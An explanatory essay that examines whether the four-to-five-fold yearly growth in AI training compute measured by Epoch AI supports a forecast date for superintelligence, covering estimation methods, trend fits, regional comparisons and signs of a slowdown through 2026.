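# Can Growth in AI Training Compute Support a Timeline to Superintelligence?

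## The argument from compute growth to a date

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. A modern model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples to improve the model's predictions. Larger models and more examples both require more arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year.

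Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, argues that growth of this kind is hard to picture, in an essay summarised by OKDiario in *La reflexión de Mustafa Suleyman, jefe de la IA de Microsoft*. Walking for two hours takes you twice as far as walking for one, and people apply the same linear thinking to AI, where the big laboratories multiply their computing capacity by about four each year. Some forecasters use this growth to predict when superintelligence will arrive, which requires several more claims.

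### How researchers count training compute

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A total in FLOP differs from a speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) roughly as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) separates total operations from hardware capacity, since a project can need a lot of one and little of the other. OKDiario gives training totals in "FLOPS", which elsewhere usually means operations per second.

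Developers sometimes publish the total for a model. When they don't, researchers estimate it, mostly in one of two ways that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives step by step. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × run time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because the work never divides perfectly among them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%. One of its examples is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Multiplying those chip-days by 86,400 seconds per day, a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip and 30% utilisation gives 8.1 × 10²¹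 FLOP.

A larger case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, it was trained on about 24,000 A100 chips, each with a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, using about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. At the usual utilisation rates, the training run would have taken roughly 64 to 107 days.

The other method counts operations from the design of the model. For language models it reduces to a short rule:

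training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a chunk of text, a little shorter than a word on average. To make a prediction, the model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the prediction, because every layer needs two calculations, one for its own parameters and one for the inputs it received. It therefore adds about four operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule includes only those active parameters.

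Epoch AI prefers this method when it knows the model's design, since it requires no guess about utilisation. The original Transformer of 2017, on which today's language models are based, needed 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP to process one token. It trained on batches of 25,000 tokens for 300,000 steps. Multiplying these figures and tripling the result to account for the backward pass gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The short rule, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. This is too high mainly because some of those parameters are in lookup tables, which the model reads without doing arithmetic on them.

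Epoch AI grades estimates of training compute by their 90% confidence intervals, which extend a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

When even less information is available, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, based on how much compute such scores normally require. It warns against using these estimates to study how test scores depend on compute, because that would be circular.

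### Converting growth rates

Some sources give compute growth as a yearly multiple and others as a doubling time, while many forecasters count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If compute multiplies by *g* each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months and gains log₁₀ *g* orders of magnitude a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
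|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 5.0 years |
| 4.5× | 5.5 months | 0.65 | 4.6 years |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 4.3 years |

Orders of magnitude are convenient because they can be added instead of multiplied, and because they make it easy to convert errors in compute into errors in time. If compute grows 4.5× a year, a threefold error in one model's compute equals about nine months of growth, and a 31-fold error equals only 2.3 years. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about a single model and still be close on the date, provided the growth rate is right.

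### What "superintelligence" and "timeline" mean

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a slightly stricter definition, requiring AI to be "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), only has to match people.

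AI that automates AI research is another separate milestone. A system could write all of a laboratory's code, or run its whole research programme, and still be worse than human experts at surgery or diplomacy. The AI Futures Project tracks one early step towards this milestone, the Automated Coder. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

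In practice people use the words loosely. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies "superintelligence" both to AI that fully automates AI research and to AI that can do every digital task. An executive order of 29 September 2026, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order gives the new term the old statutory definition of AI, so a simple recommendation system may now count as Super Intelligence in federal usage.

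A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated capability arrives, such as a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2050. A headline that reports only "2035" leaves out everything but the median. Two people who disagree about a date may have different capabilities in mind, so it helps to check that first.

### The four premises

Stated in full, the argument from compute to a date has four premises:

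1. The compute used to train the largest models has grown four to five times a year.
2. It will go on growing at about that rate for long enough.
3. More training compute yields more capability in a predictable way.
4. Superintelligence lies at a level of training compute that forecasters can estimate.

If all four hold, the number of years until superintelligence is the gap between today's largest training run and the required compute, divided by annual growth, with both measured in orders of magnitude. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence needs a million times the compute of today's largest run. That gap is six orders of magnitude, and at 4.5× a year it would take 9.2 years to close.

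Nobody knows exactly how much compute is required, so a careful forecaster assigns the requirement a probability distribution and derives a distribution of dates from it. For example, *A compute based framework for thinking about the future* centres the requirement for transformative AI, a milestone defined by its effect on the economy and society, on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If training compute grows 4.5× a year, one standard deviation moves the date by 4.6 years in either direction. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* takes the same approach more formally, combining an estimated compute requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, investment and the cost of computing to calculate the probability that developers can meet the requirement in a given year.

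Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, made a similar argument in a 2024 interview with Filan, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. His milestone was AI that can replace human scientists. He thought 10²⁶ FLOP would not be enough, since models had nearly reached it, and 10⁴⁰ would be more than needed, since by one estimate that would suffice to rerun human evolution. His distribution for the compute required was roughly flat between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶. He expected compute to grow fourfold a year until about 2030 and more slowly after that, and thought the total increase might reach around ten orders of magnitude at some point between 2030 and 2050. He also warned against taking any particular threshold very seriously.

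The best-known version of the argument is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He counts orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He estimates that compute and algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, and projects a further 100,000-fold increase in effective compute in the four years to the end of 2027. The trend rates alone would give a 10,000-fold increase, so his projection requires hardware or algorithms to improve faster than trend, which his ranges allow.

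Aschenbrenner uses a comparison with schoolchildren where the other versions of the argument use an estimated threshold in FLOP. He compares GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argues that another jump of the same size could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job. He admits that the comparison is highly imperfect.

In his account, superintelligence comes later, once AI systems speed up AI research. Compute growth therefore only has to produce AI that can automate research, but the argument also needs the premise that automated research will then lead to superintelligence. Trends in training compute cannot settle whether that premise is true, and Reed (2026) rejects it in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating research and development is not sufficient.

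### What happens when a premise fails

The date depends on every premise, so one false premise is enough to undermine it, but some errors matter more than others. If compute actually grows 3× a year, the million-fold increase takes 12.6 years instead of 9.2. An early slowdown would cause a longer delay. If compute grows 4.5× a year for three years and 1.5× a year after that, the same increase takes about 26 years.

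The argument fails in a different way if the link between compute and capability breaks down. A developer could then pass the supposed threshold with a model that is better at some tasks and no better at others, so passing it would have no particular significance. The argument also needs a credible estimate of the threshold. Without one, a forecaster can use the growth curve to project how large training runs will be in 2030, but not to determine whether a run of that size is enough for superintelligence.

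These failures mean that the trend in compute doesn't support a date for superintelligence, but they aren't evidence that superintelligence is far away. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability needs, so superintelligence could arrive sooner than a compute forecast implies, even if compute growth stalls.

### Why forecasters start from compute

Forecasters start with compute, despite how much can go wrong, mainly because it can be counted. Capability has no natural unit, and Sevilla concedes that progress in what AI can do is a bit harder to quantify than progress in what goes into it. Even a rough FLOP estimate puts a model from 2012 and a model from 2024 on the same scale.

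Compute has also grown steadily enough for people to forecast it years ahead. Filan recalls a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, wrote around 2021. It put the training compute of 2024's largest model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Epoch AI later estimated for Google's Gemini Ultra. The match is impressive, but it concerns the size of training runs and is little guide to what the models could do.

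Epoch AI called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have" and attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to greater scale. Other ways of predicting capabilities have a poor record. Aschenbrenner gives the example of MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of them, and machine-learning researchers in a survey predicted little progress over the coming years. By mid-2022 the best models solved 50%. He argues that people who had extrapolated from scale were less surprised than those who relied on their sense of what was hard.

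Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that AI companies are currently building data centres because they too believe that more data and computing power make AI more capable. Whether or not the belief is correct, it influences how much compute companies buy, which gives forecasters another reason to watch compute.

Epoch AI proposed the four-to-five-fold rate only as a baseline for future growth in compute, before accounting for bottlenecks or speed-ups. That covers the first premise and part of the second.

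## What the four-to-five-fold figure measures

The four-to-five-fold rate comes from a study that Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán published with Epoch AI in May 2024. They fitted growth curves to several overlapping groups of AI models, got rates from about 3× to almost 10× a year, and recommended "4-5x" as a summary of recent growth. The range is therefore a judgement about which fits matter most rather than a confidence interval.

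The study's totals leave out a company's experiments and abandoned runs, as well as the computing that answers users' questions.

### Which models the study counted

The data come from Epoch AI's database of AI models. Sevilla told Filan that he and his colleague Pablo Villalobos started it by listing about a hundred important machine-learning papers and the resources behind each one. Epoch AI's 2022 study of the same trend had compute estimates for 98 models released since 2010, and the 2024 study had 333.

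All 333 were "notable" models. A model qualified if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a well-known benchmark, it had historical importance, or many people used it in a product. Sevilla and Roldán warn that the list omits some models and lacks compute estimates for others.

Epoch AI has since raised the citation threshold to 5,000 and now lets a model qualify on cost alone, according to its *Inclusion*, part of the database's documentation. To qualify this way, a model must have cost more than $1 million to train, or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Models below that threshold need citations, users or a record score. The cost rule therefore selects models by training cost, which is very close to training compute, the quantity under study. As a result, a new fit to today's database may differ from the 2024 result even if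 the industry has not changed.

Notable models vary enormously in size. In a later list from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, has an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Octo-Base, a robotics model released a week later, has 5.8 × 10²⁰, about 65,000 times less. In a fit to 428 models from that list, the release date explained only 60% of the variation in compute, measured in orders of magnitude. (The accompanying text gives the growth rate as 4.4× a year and the results table gives 4.7×.)

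One large training run can also count several times in the list, because Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the total for any model built on it. Google's PaLM appears with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and so do U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which Google made by training PaLM a little further.

For the argument about superintelligence, the largest models matter more than typical notable ones. Sevilla and Roldán define a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. A model that made the top ten in 2015 therefore stays in the data even though it is tiny by today's standards. The choice of ten makes little difference, since any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives growth of between 5.15× and 5.44× a year from 2010 to May 2024.

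### The fitted growth rates

Growth by a constant factor looks like a straight line when the vertical axis shows orders of magnitude. The basic fit is therefore

log₁₀(training compute) = *a* + *b* × time in years

and the yearly growth factor is 10ᵇ.

To estimate the uncertainty in each slope, Sevilla and Roldán drew a random sample from their list of models, allowing repeats, and fitted the line again. They did this a thousand times. A 90% interval covers the middle 90% of the resulting slopes.

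| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable models, recent | Feb 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
| Frontier models, single trend | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo outliers | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Frontier models, with AlphaGo outliers | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
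| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| OpenAI's largest models | Aug 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2× |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1× |
| Meta AI's largest models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1× |

The study labels two of these intervals, the ones for Meta and for the ten largest language models, as 90% in the text but 80% in its summary table.

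The intervals show how much each slope depends on which models happen to be in the data. They don't account for systematic errors in the compute estimates. Suppose Epoch AI's estimates were accurate for models from 2018 but drifted upwards until they were three times the true value for models from 2024. A measured rate of 4.2× a year would then correspond to a true rate of about 3.5×.

### The slowdown around 2018

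The training compute of frontier models grew by an average of 5.3× a year over the whole period, but the growth rate changed during that time. Sevilla and Roldán compared four curves: a straight line, a line with a bend, a line with a sudden jump, and a hyperbola, on which growth keeps accelerating. More flexible curves always fit the data at least slightly better, so they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises a curve for each extra parameter. Lower scores are better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than ten as very strong evidence.

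For notable models as a whole, the single line had the best score, 1,352, but its lead was too small to rule out an acceleration. For frontier models, a line that bends in 2018 fit clearly better. It scored 202 against 222 for the single line (lower is better) and did better in every random sample. After the bend, training compute grew 4.2× a year.

That result leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind released in 2017. Most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, and the study's estimates put them far above the trend. Because they fall at the end of the early period, including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, and the bent line then gives recent growth of only 3.3× a year.

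The 3.3× also depends on the shape of the curve. With the AlphaGo systems included, the line with a jump scores better than the bent line (195 against 201, where lower is better) and puts recent growth at 4.4× a year, although the study's text calls the bent line the best fit. Epoch AI also seems to have revised its estimates for the outliers. Its later list gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master 3.4 × 10²⁰, each less than a tenth of the 6.6 × 10²¹ it gives for GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016. At those values neither AlphaGo system would be an outlier, and there would be little reason to worry about the 3.3× figure.

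It is uncertain why growth slowed. Sevilla and Roldán suggest that early experiments used much less compute than was available, so researchers could scale up quickly with the hardware they already had, but that going beyond about 10²² FLOP required dedicated clusters and better chips. They say they aren't confident in this explanation.

Language models show a similar pattern a little later. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5× a year from June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, to May 2024. These models began well below the largest game-playing and vision models, and developers scaled them up quickly once they proved useful. The largest language models had caught up with the overall frontier by about mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and then grew about 5× a year. The choice of curve matters here too, since a fit with a jump scores about as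 well and gives 6.7× a year. Extending the 9.5× trend would assume that language models could keep catching up indefinitely.

### How analysts' choices change the rate

Before 2024, Epoch AI defined the frontier differently, by how far a model's training compute exceeded the average for its time. Using that definition, its 2022 paper found that the training compute of the largest models grew 2.3× a year between 2016 and 2022. Applied to the 2024 data for the period since 2010, the same definition gives 3.7× a year, compared with 5.3× for the running top ten.

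The growth rate can be higher for a single well-known series. Training compute for OpenAI's main GPT models grew 10.9× a year, but there were only five of them and the 90% interval runs from 4× to 63×. Epoch AI's current headline figure covers only language models since 2020, a narrower scope than the 2024 figure. *Trends in AI*, an Epoch AI dashboard updated in November 2026, puts growth in these models' training compute at 5× a year, based on the five largest at any time.

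Yearly medians are much less stable. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on competition between states, finds that the median training compute of notable models rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 and 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. The compute used in frontier training runs did not grow this unevenly. A median depends on the middle of the list, so it can jump when the mix of models changes, even if the largest ones keep growing steadily.

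The million-fold increase in the earlier illustration would take 8.3 years at 5.3× a year and 11.6 years at 3.3×. Most of the evidence supports a rate near the middle of this range, and 4.2× is the study's best-supported result for the recent frontier.

### Checking the rate from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Sevilla and Roldán also tested whether their rate could reproduce the size of later models. They started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in late May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, 2.8 years later. Growth of 4× a year multiplies compute by about 48 over that time, and growth of 5× multiplies it by about 90:

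3 × 10²³ × 48 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

3 × 10²³ × 90 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between the two, which implies growth of about 4.5× a year. The study makes the same comparison for Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023. The prediction is between 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵.

This is less impressive than it looks, because both models were already in the data used to calculate the growth rate. The paper also includes a fairer test, which uses only data available in mid-2020. Up to June 2020, training compute had grown 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× a year for frontier models. Those rates predict between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The estimate of GPT-4's training compute falls within that range, but the top of the range is almost nine times the bottom.

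The estimate for GPT-4 is also speculative and could be 31 times too high or too low. Even if GPT-3's total is right, growth between the two models could have been anywhere from 1.3× to 15× a year. The trend as a whole is much more certain because it draws on many models whose errors partly cancel, and the comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4 adds little to it.

### Whether the figure describes U.S. training compute

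The four-to-five-fold rate covers models from around the world, although it sometimes appears in discussions of American AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers, cites Sevilla and Roldán for growth of about fourfold a year. The citation appears at the start of a chapter on AI's influence on the US economy, without mention that the figure is global. The chapter's chart of training compute includes HyperCLOVA, a model from the South Korean company Naver.

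No published source appears to give a growth rate for American training compute alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) plots American and Chinese models separately but doesn't fit a trend to either. It notes that recent comparisons "cannot be fully substantiated", since American developers have not reported their training compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are both American, so the growth of 4.5× a year between them gives a rough US rate, but it is based on only two models and a speculative estimate.

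The nearest thing to a regional trend is Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese models with those developed elsewhere, using data up to 7 January 2025. A model counts as Chinese if at least one of its developers is headquartered in mainland China. Epoch AI took the models that ranked in their group's top ten by training compute when released, then kept only language and multimodal models released since 2018, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Training compute had grown 2.9× a year since late 2021 for the Chinese models and 4.8× a year since 2018 for the others.

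Most of the largest models outside China are American, so 4.8× is probably close to the American rate. But the group also includes models from companies such as Mistral, in France. Some developers would also be hard to classify in a strictly American series. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and belongs to a company in California.

The gap between the two trends also depends on statistical choices. Epoch AI considered several curves for each group and, when their BIC scores were nearly equal, chose between them on other grounds, such as how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Choosing strictly by the lowest BIC would have given annual growth of 3.5× for China and 4.3× for the rest. The non-Chinese frontier pulls ahead by another 66% each year on the published rates, but by 23% on the lowest-BIC rates. Looking only at the largest model at each moment gives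 3.1× for China and 4.2× for the rest. Chinese growth is slower in every version, but how much slower is uncertain.

"U.S. training compute" could also mean computing done in the United States, whoever pays for it. The two meanings give quite different figures. According to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), the United States accounted for 154 of the 331 models above 10²³ FLOP as of 2024, or 47%. In May 2025 it hosted about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity. The first figure counts models and the second measures hardware, so they can't be compared directly or used interchangeably.

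In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) similarly found that about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset was in the United States. The dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They note that many of these machines can be used remotely through cloud services, so their location doesn't necessarily determine who uses them. For example, a European company can train a model in Virginia, and Epoch AI's comparison would classify that model by the location of its developer's headquarters.

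### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

In the hardware formula, training compute is the product of four factors, so its growth rate is the product of their growth rates. Epoch AI estimated three of the factors separately for the ten largest models at each point since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
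| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The shares compare the logarithms of the growth rates because the factors multiply. The three growth rates multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group. The two figures differ because many models have data on only some of the factors. For models with data on all three, the product grows 4.3× a year, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between this rate and the direct measurement.

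Utilisation, the fourth factor, seems to have added little. Estimates were available for only 22 models, and utilisation rose about 1.1× a year among them, so Epoch AI left it out.

Faster chips accounted for only about a quarter of the growth. Most of it came from developers using more chips and running them for longer, which takes more money and time. Run length is the factor least able to keep growing, since at 1.53× a year runs would become about thirteen times longer in six years. If runs had stayed the same length, training compute would have grown about 2.7× a year instead of 4.2×.

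Data on supercomputers roughly match the four-to-five-fold figure. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and early 2025, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6× a year. Multiplying 2.5 by Epoch AI's 1.53 for longer training runs gives 3.8× a year. Leading systems owned by companies grew 2.7× a year, which gives 4.1×. This match is reassuring, but the two datasets overlap because Pilz and colleagues took some of their information from Epoch AI's database of models.

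Some of the gain in chip speed comes from less precise arithmetic. Over these years developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers, which chips can process faster. Epoch AI counts each operation equally whatever its precision, so one FLOP in a recent model may represent slightly less work than one FLOP in an older model. It is unclear how much this affects the trend, since developers adopted the shorter formats because models trained well with them.

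### Compute estimates inferred from test scores

In the comparison with China, Epoch AI had to infer the training compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores, a method statisticians call imputation.

Epoch AI starts with models whose compute and benchmark scores are known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, then uses the curve to estimate a model's unknown compute from its score. Using many benchmarks makes the result more reliable, and Epoch AI checks the curves by leaving out some of the scores and seeing how much the estimates change. Where it can, it also considers how much hardware the developer had.

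This is a reasonable way to fill gaps when describing growth. Leaving out GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would remove some of the most important models of 2024, and Epoch AI reports that adding the 11 estimates did not noticeably change the growth rates. The estimates account for at most 11 of the 109 models in the final comparison.

Epoch AI warns against using the same estimates to test whether compute predicts capability, because each imputed point makes the relationship look stronger without providing any evidence for it. Suppose the curve for some benchmark passes through a score of 70% at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a new model scores 70%. Imputation assigns the model 10²⁵ FLOP, so on a chart of scores against compute it will sit exactly on the curve, even if its developer used 3 × 10²⁴.

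Imputation can also overestimate compute when algorithms improve. If a developer finds a way to reach the same score with a third of the compute, a curve based on older models will put its training compute at three times the true figure. If methods improve every year and the curve stays the same, estimated compute will rise even when actual compute doesn't. Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models from 2024, it used only models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient. This helps only if the efficiency of the model being estimated is roughly known, and developers who keep their compute secret usually keep their methods secret too.

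Epoch AI records in its database how it estimated each model's compute, so researchers who study the link between compute and capability can remove the imputed values. Doing so leaves them with fewer of the leading commercial models, which forecasters most want to understand.

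## Whether the trend still holds

Sevilla and Roldán's data end in May 2024, so their growth rate can be checked against larger models released since then. The largest publicly known is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Growth of 4× to 5× a year from GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, March 2023) predicts between 5 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, which puts Grok 4 at the bottom of the range. A longer comparison starts from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and came out 5.1 years before Grok 4:

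growth per year = (5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 × 10²³)^(1/5.1) ≈ 4.3

With the central estimate of Grok 4's training compute, the growth rate is very close to the 4.2× that the 2024 study found for recent frontier models, so the trend held until the middle of 2025. That estimate is uncertain, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from late 2025, mentions a suggestion of 10²⁷ FLOP, which it calls dubious, and other estimates closer to 10²⁶. Those figures would change the growth rate to 4.9× and 3.1×, respectively.

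### The public record since Grok 4

If the line from GPT-3 continues to early December 2026, it reaches a much higher level than any known training run.

| Training compute in FLOP | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4× a year from GPT-3 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 5× a year from GPT-3 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The largest known training run used a fifth of the compute that 4× annual growth predicts for now, which puts it about 14 months behind that trend. If nobody has trained a model with more compute, growth since GPT-3 has averaged only 3.1× a year.

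The last row relies on information from Epoch AI that may be out of date. In September 2026, an Epoch AI summary of findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. But the same summary listed Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest data centre, and separate Epoch AI records show that Meta's Prometheus site had overtaken it in May.

Epoch AI's headline estimate that training compute grows 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, shows no slowdown, but it may not cover the past year. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the trend among the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5× a year from January 2020, the increase would reach 10,000-fold around September 2025 and about 60,000-fold by November 2026, when Epoch AI updated the dashboard. Data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, according to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Frontier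 labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Developers may simply have trained larger models without publishing their size. They have had enough hardware to do so. Researchers measure a stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power, and one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The New Carlisle site had about 690,000 H100e in March 2026. At 40% utilisation, a run on the 4× line would have taken it:

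2.5 × 10²⁷ ÷ (690,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 9.1 × 10⁶ seconds, or 105 days

So a secret run of this size was physically possible in a single data centre, as long as the centre did nothing else for three and a half months.

The other explanation is that the largest runs stopped growing so fast. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, gave a reason to expect this in his interview with Transformer. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI would have had to set aside about half its chips for three months, though it also needed chips for experiments and users. He called this "pretty irresponsible" and expected no new pretraining run of that size before 2027. The 4× line passed 10²⁷ FLOP in April 2026, so his forecast implied a delay of at least nine months.

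The size of the largest training run in 2026 is unknown, but available information about individual companies provides some evidence of a slowdown.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke that pattern. It very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This comparison covers only the final training run. The total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

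Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then improves its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new post-training techniques for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

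Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training can cut its pretraining budget from $200 million to $20 million and get the same result. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

New post-training techniques explain how OpenAI could use less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but OpenAI could also have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got a better one. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Post-training requires good training tasks, which take time to design and collect, and many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model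 is also cheaper to run, but it is unclear how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then trained a smaller one to imitate it.

Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and further increases would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also acknowledged that there might be harder obstacles, such as a shortage of good text for pretraining or of tasks for reinforcement learning.

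OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but the evidence on their size is indirect. In November 2026 it published measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and have improved a lot since GPT-5.3. Larger pretraining runs would produce that pattern, but so would better training methods.

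### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These included some of the models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that some models had used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the discussion site LessWrong relays McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training.

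These models therefore used less than a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute and less than a twenty-fifth of what the 4× line predicts for December 2026. They used at most about five times as much compute as GPT-4, which is more than three years old.

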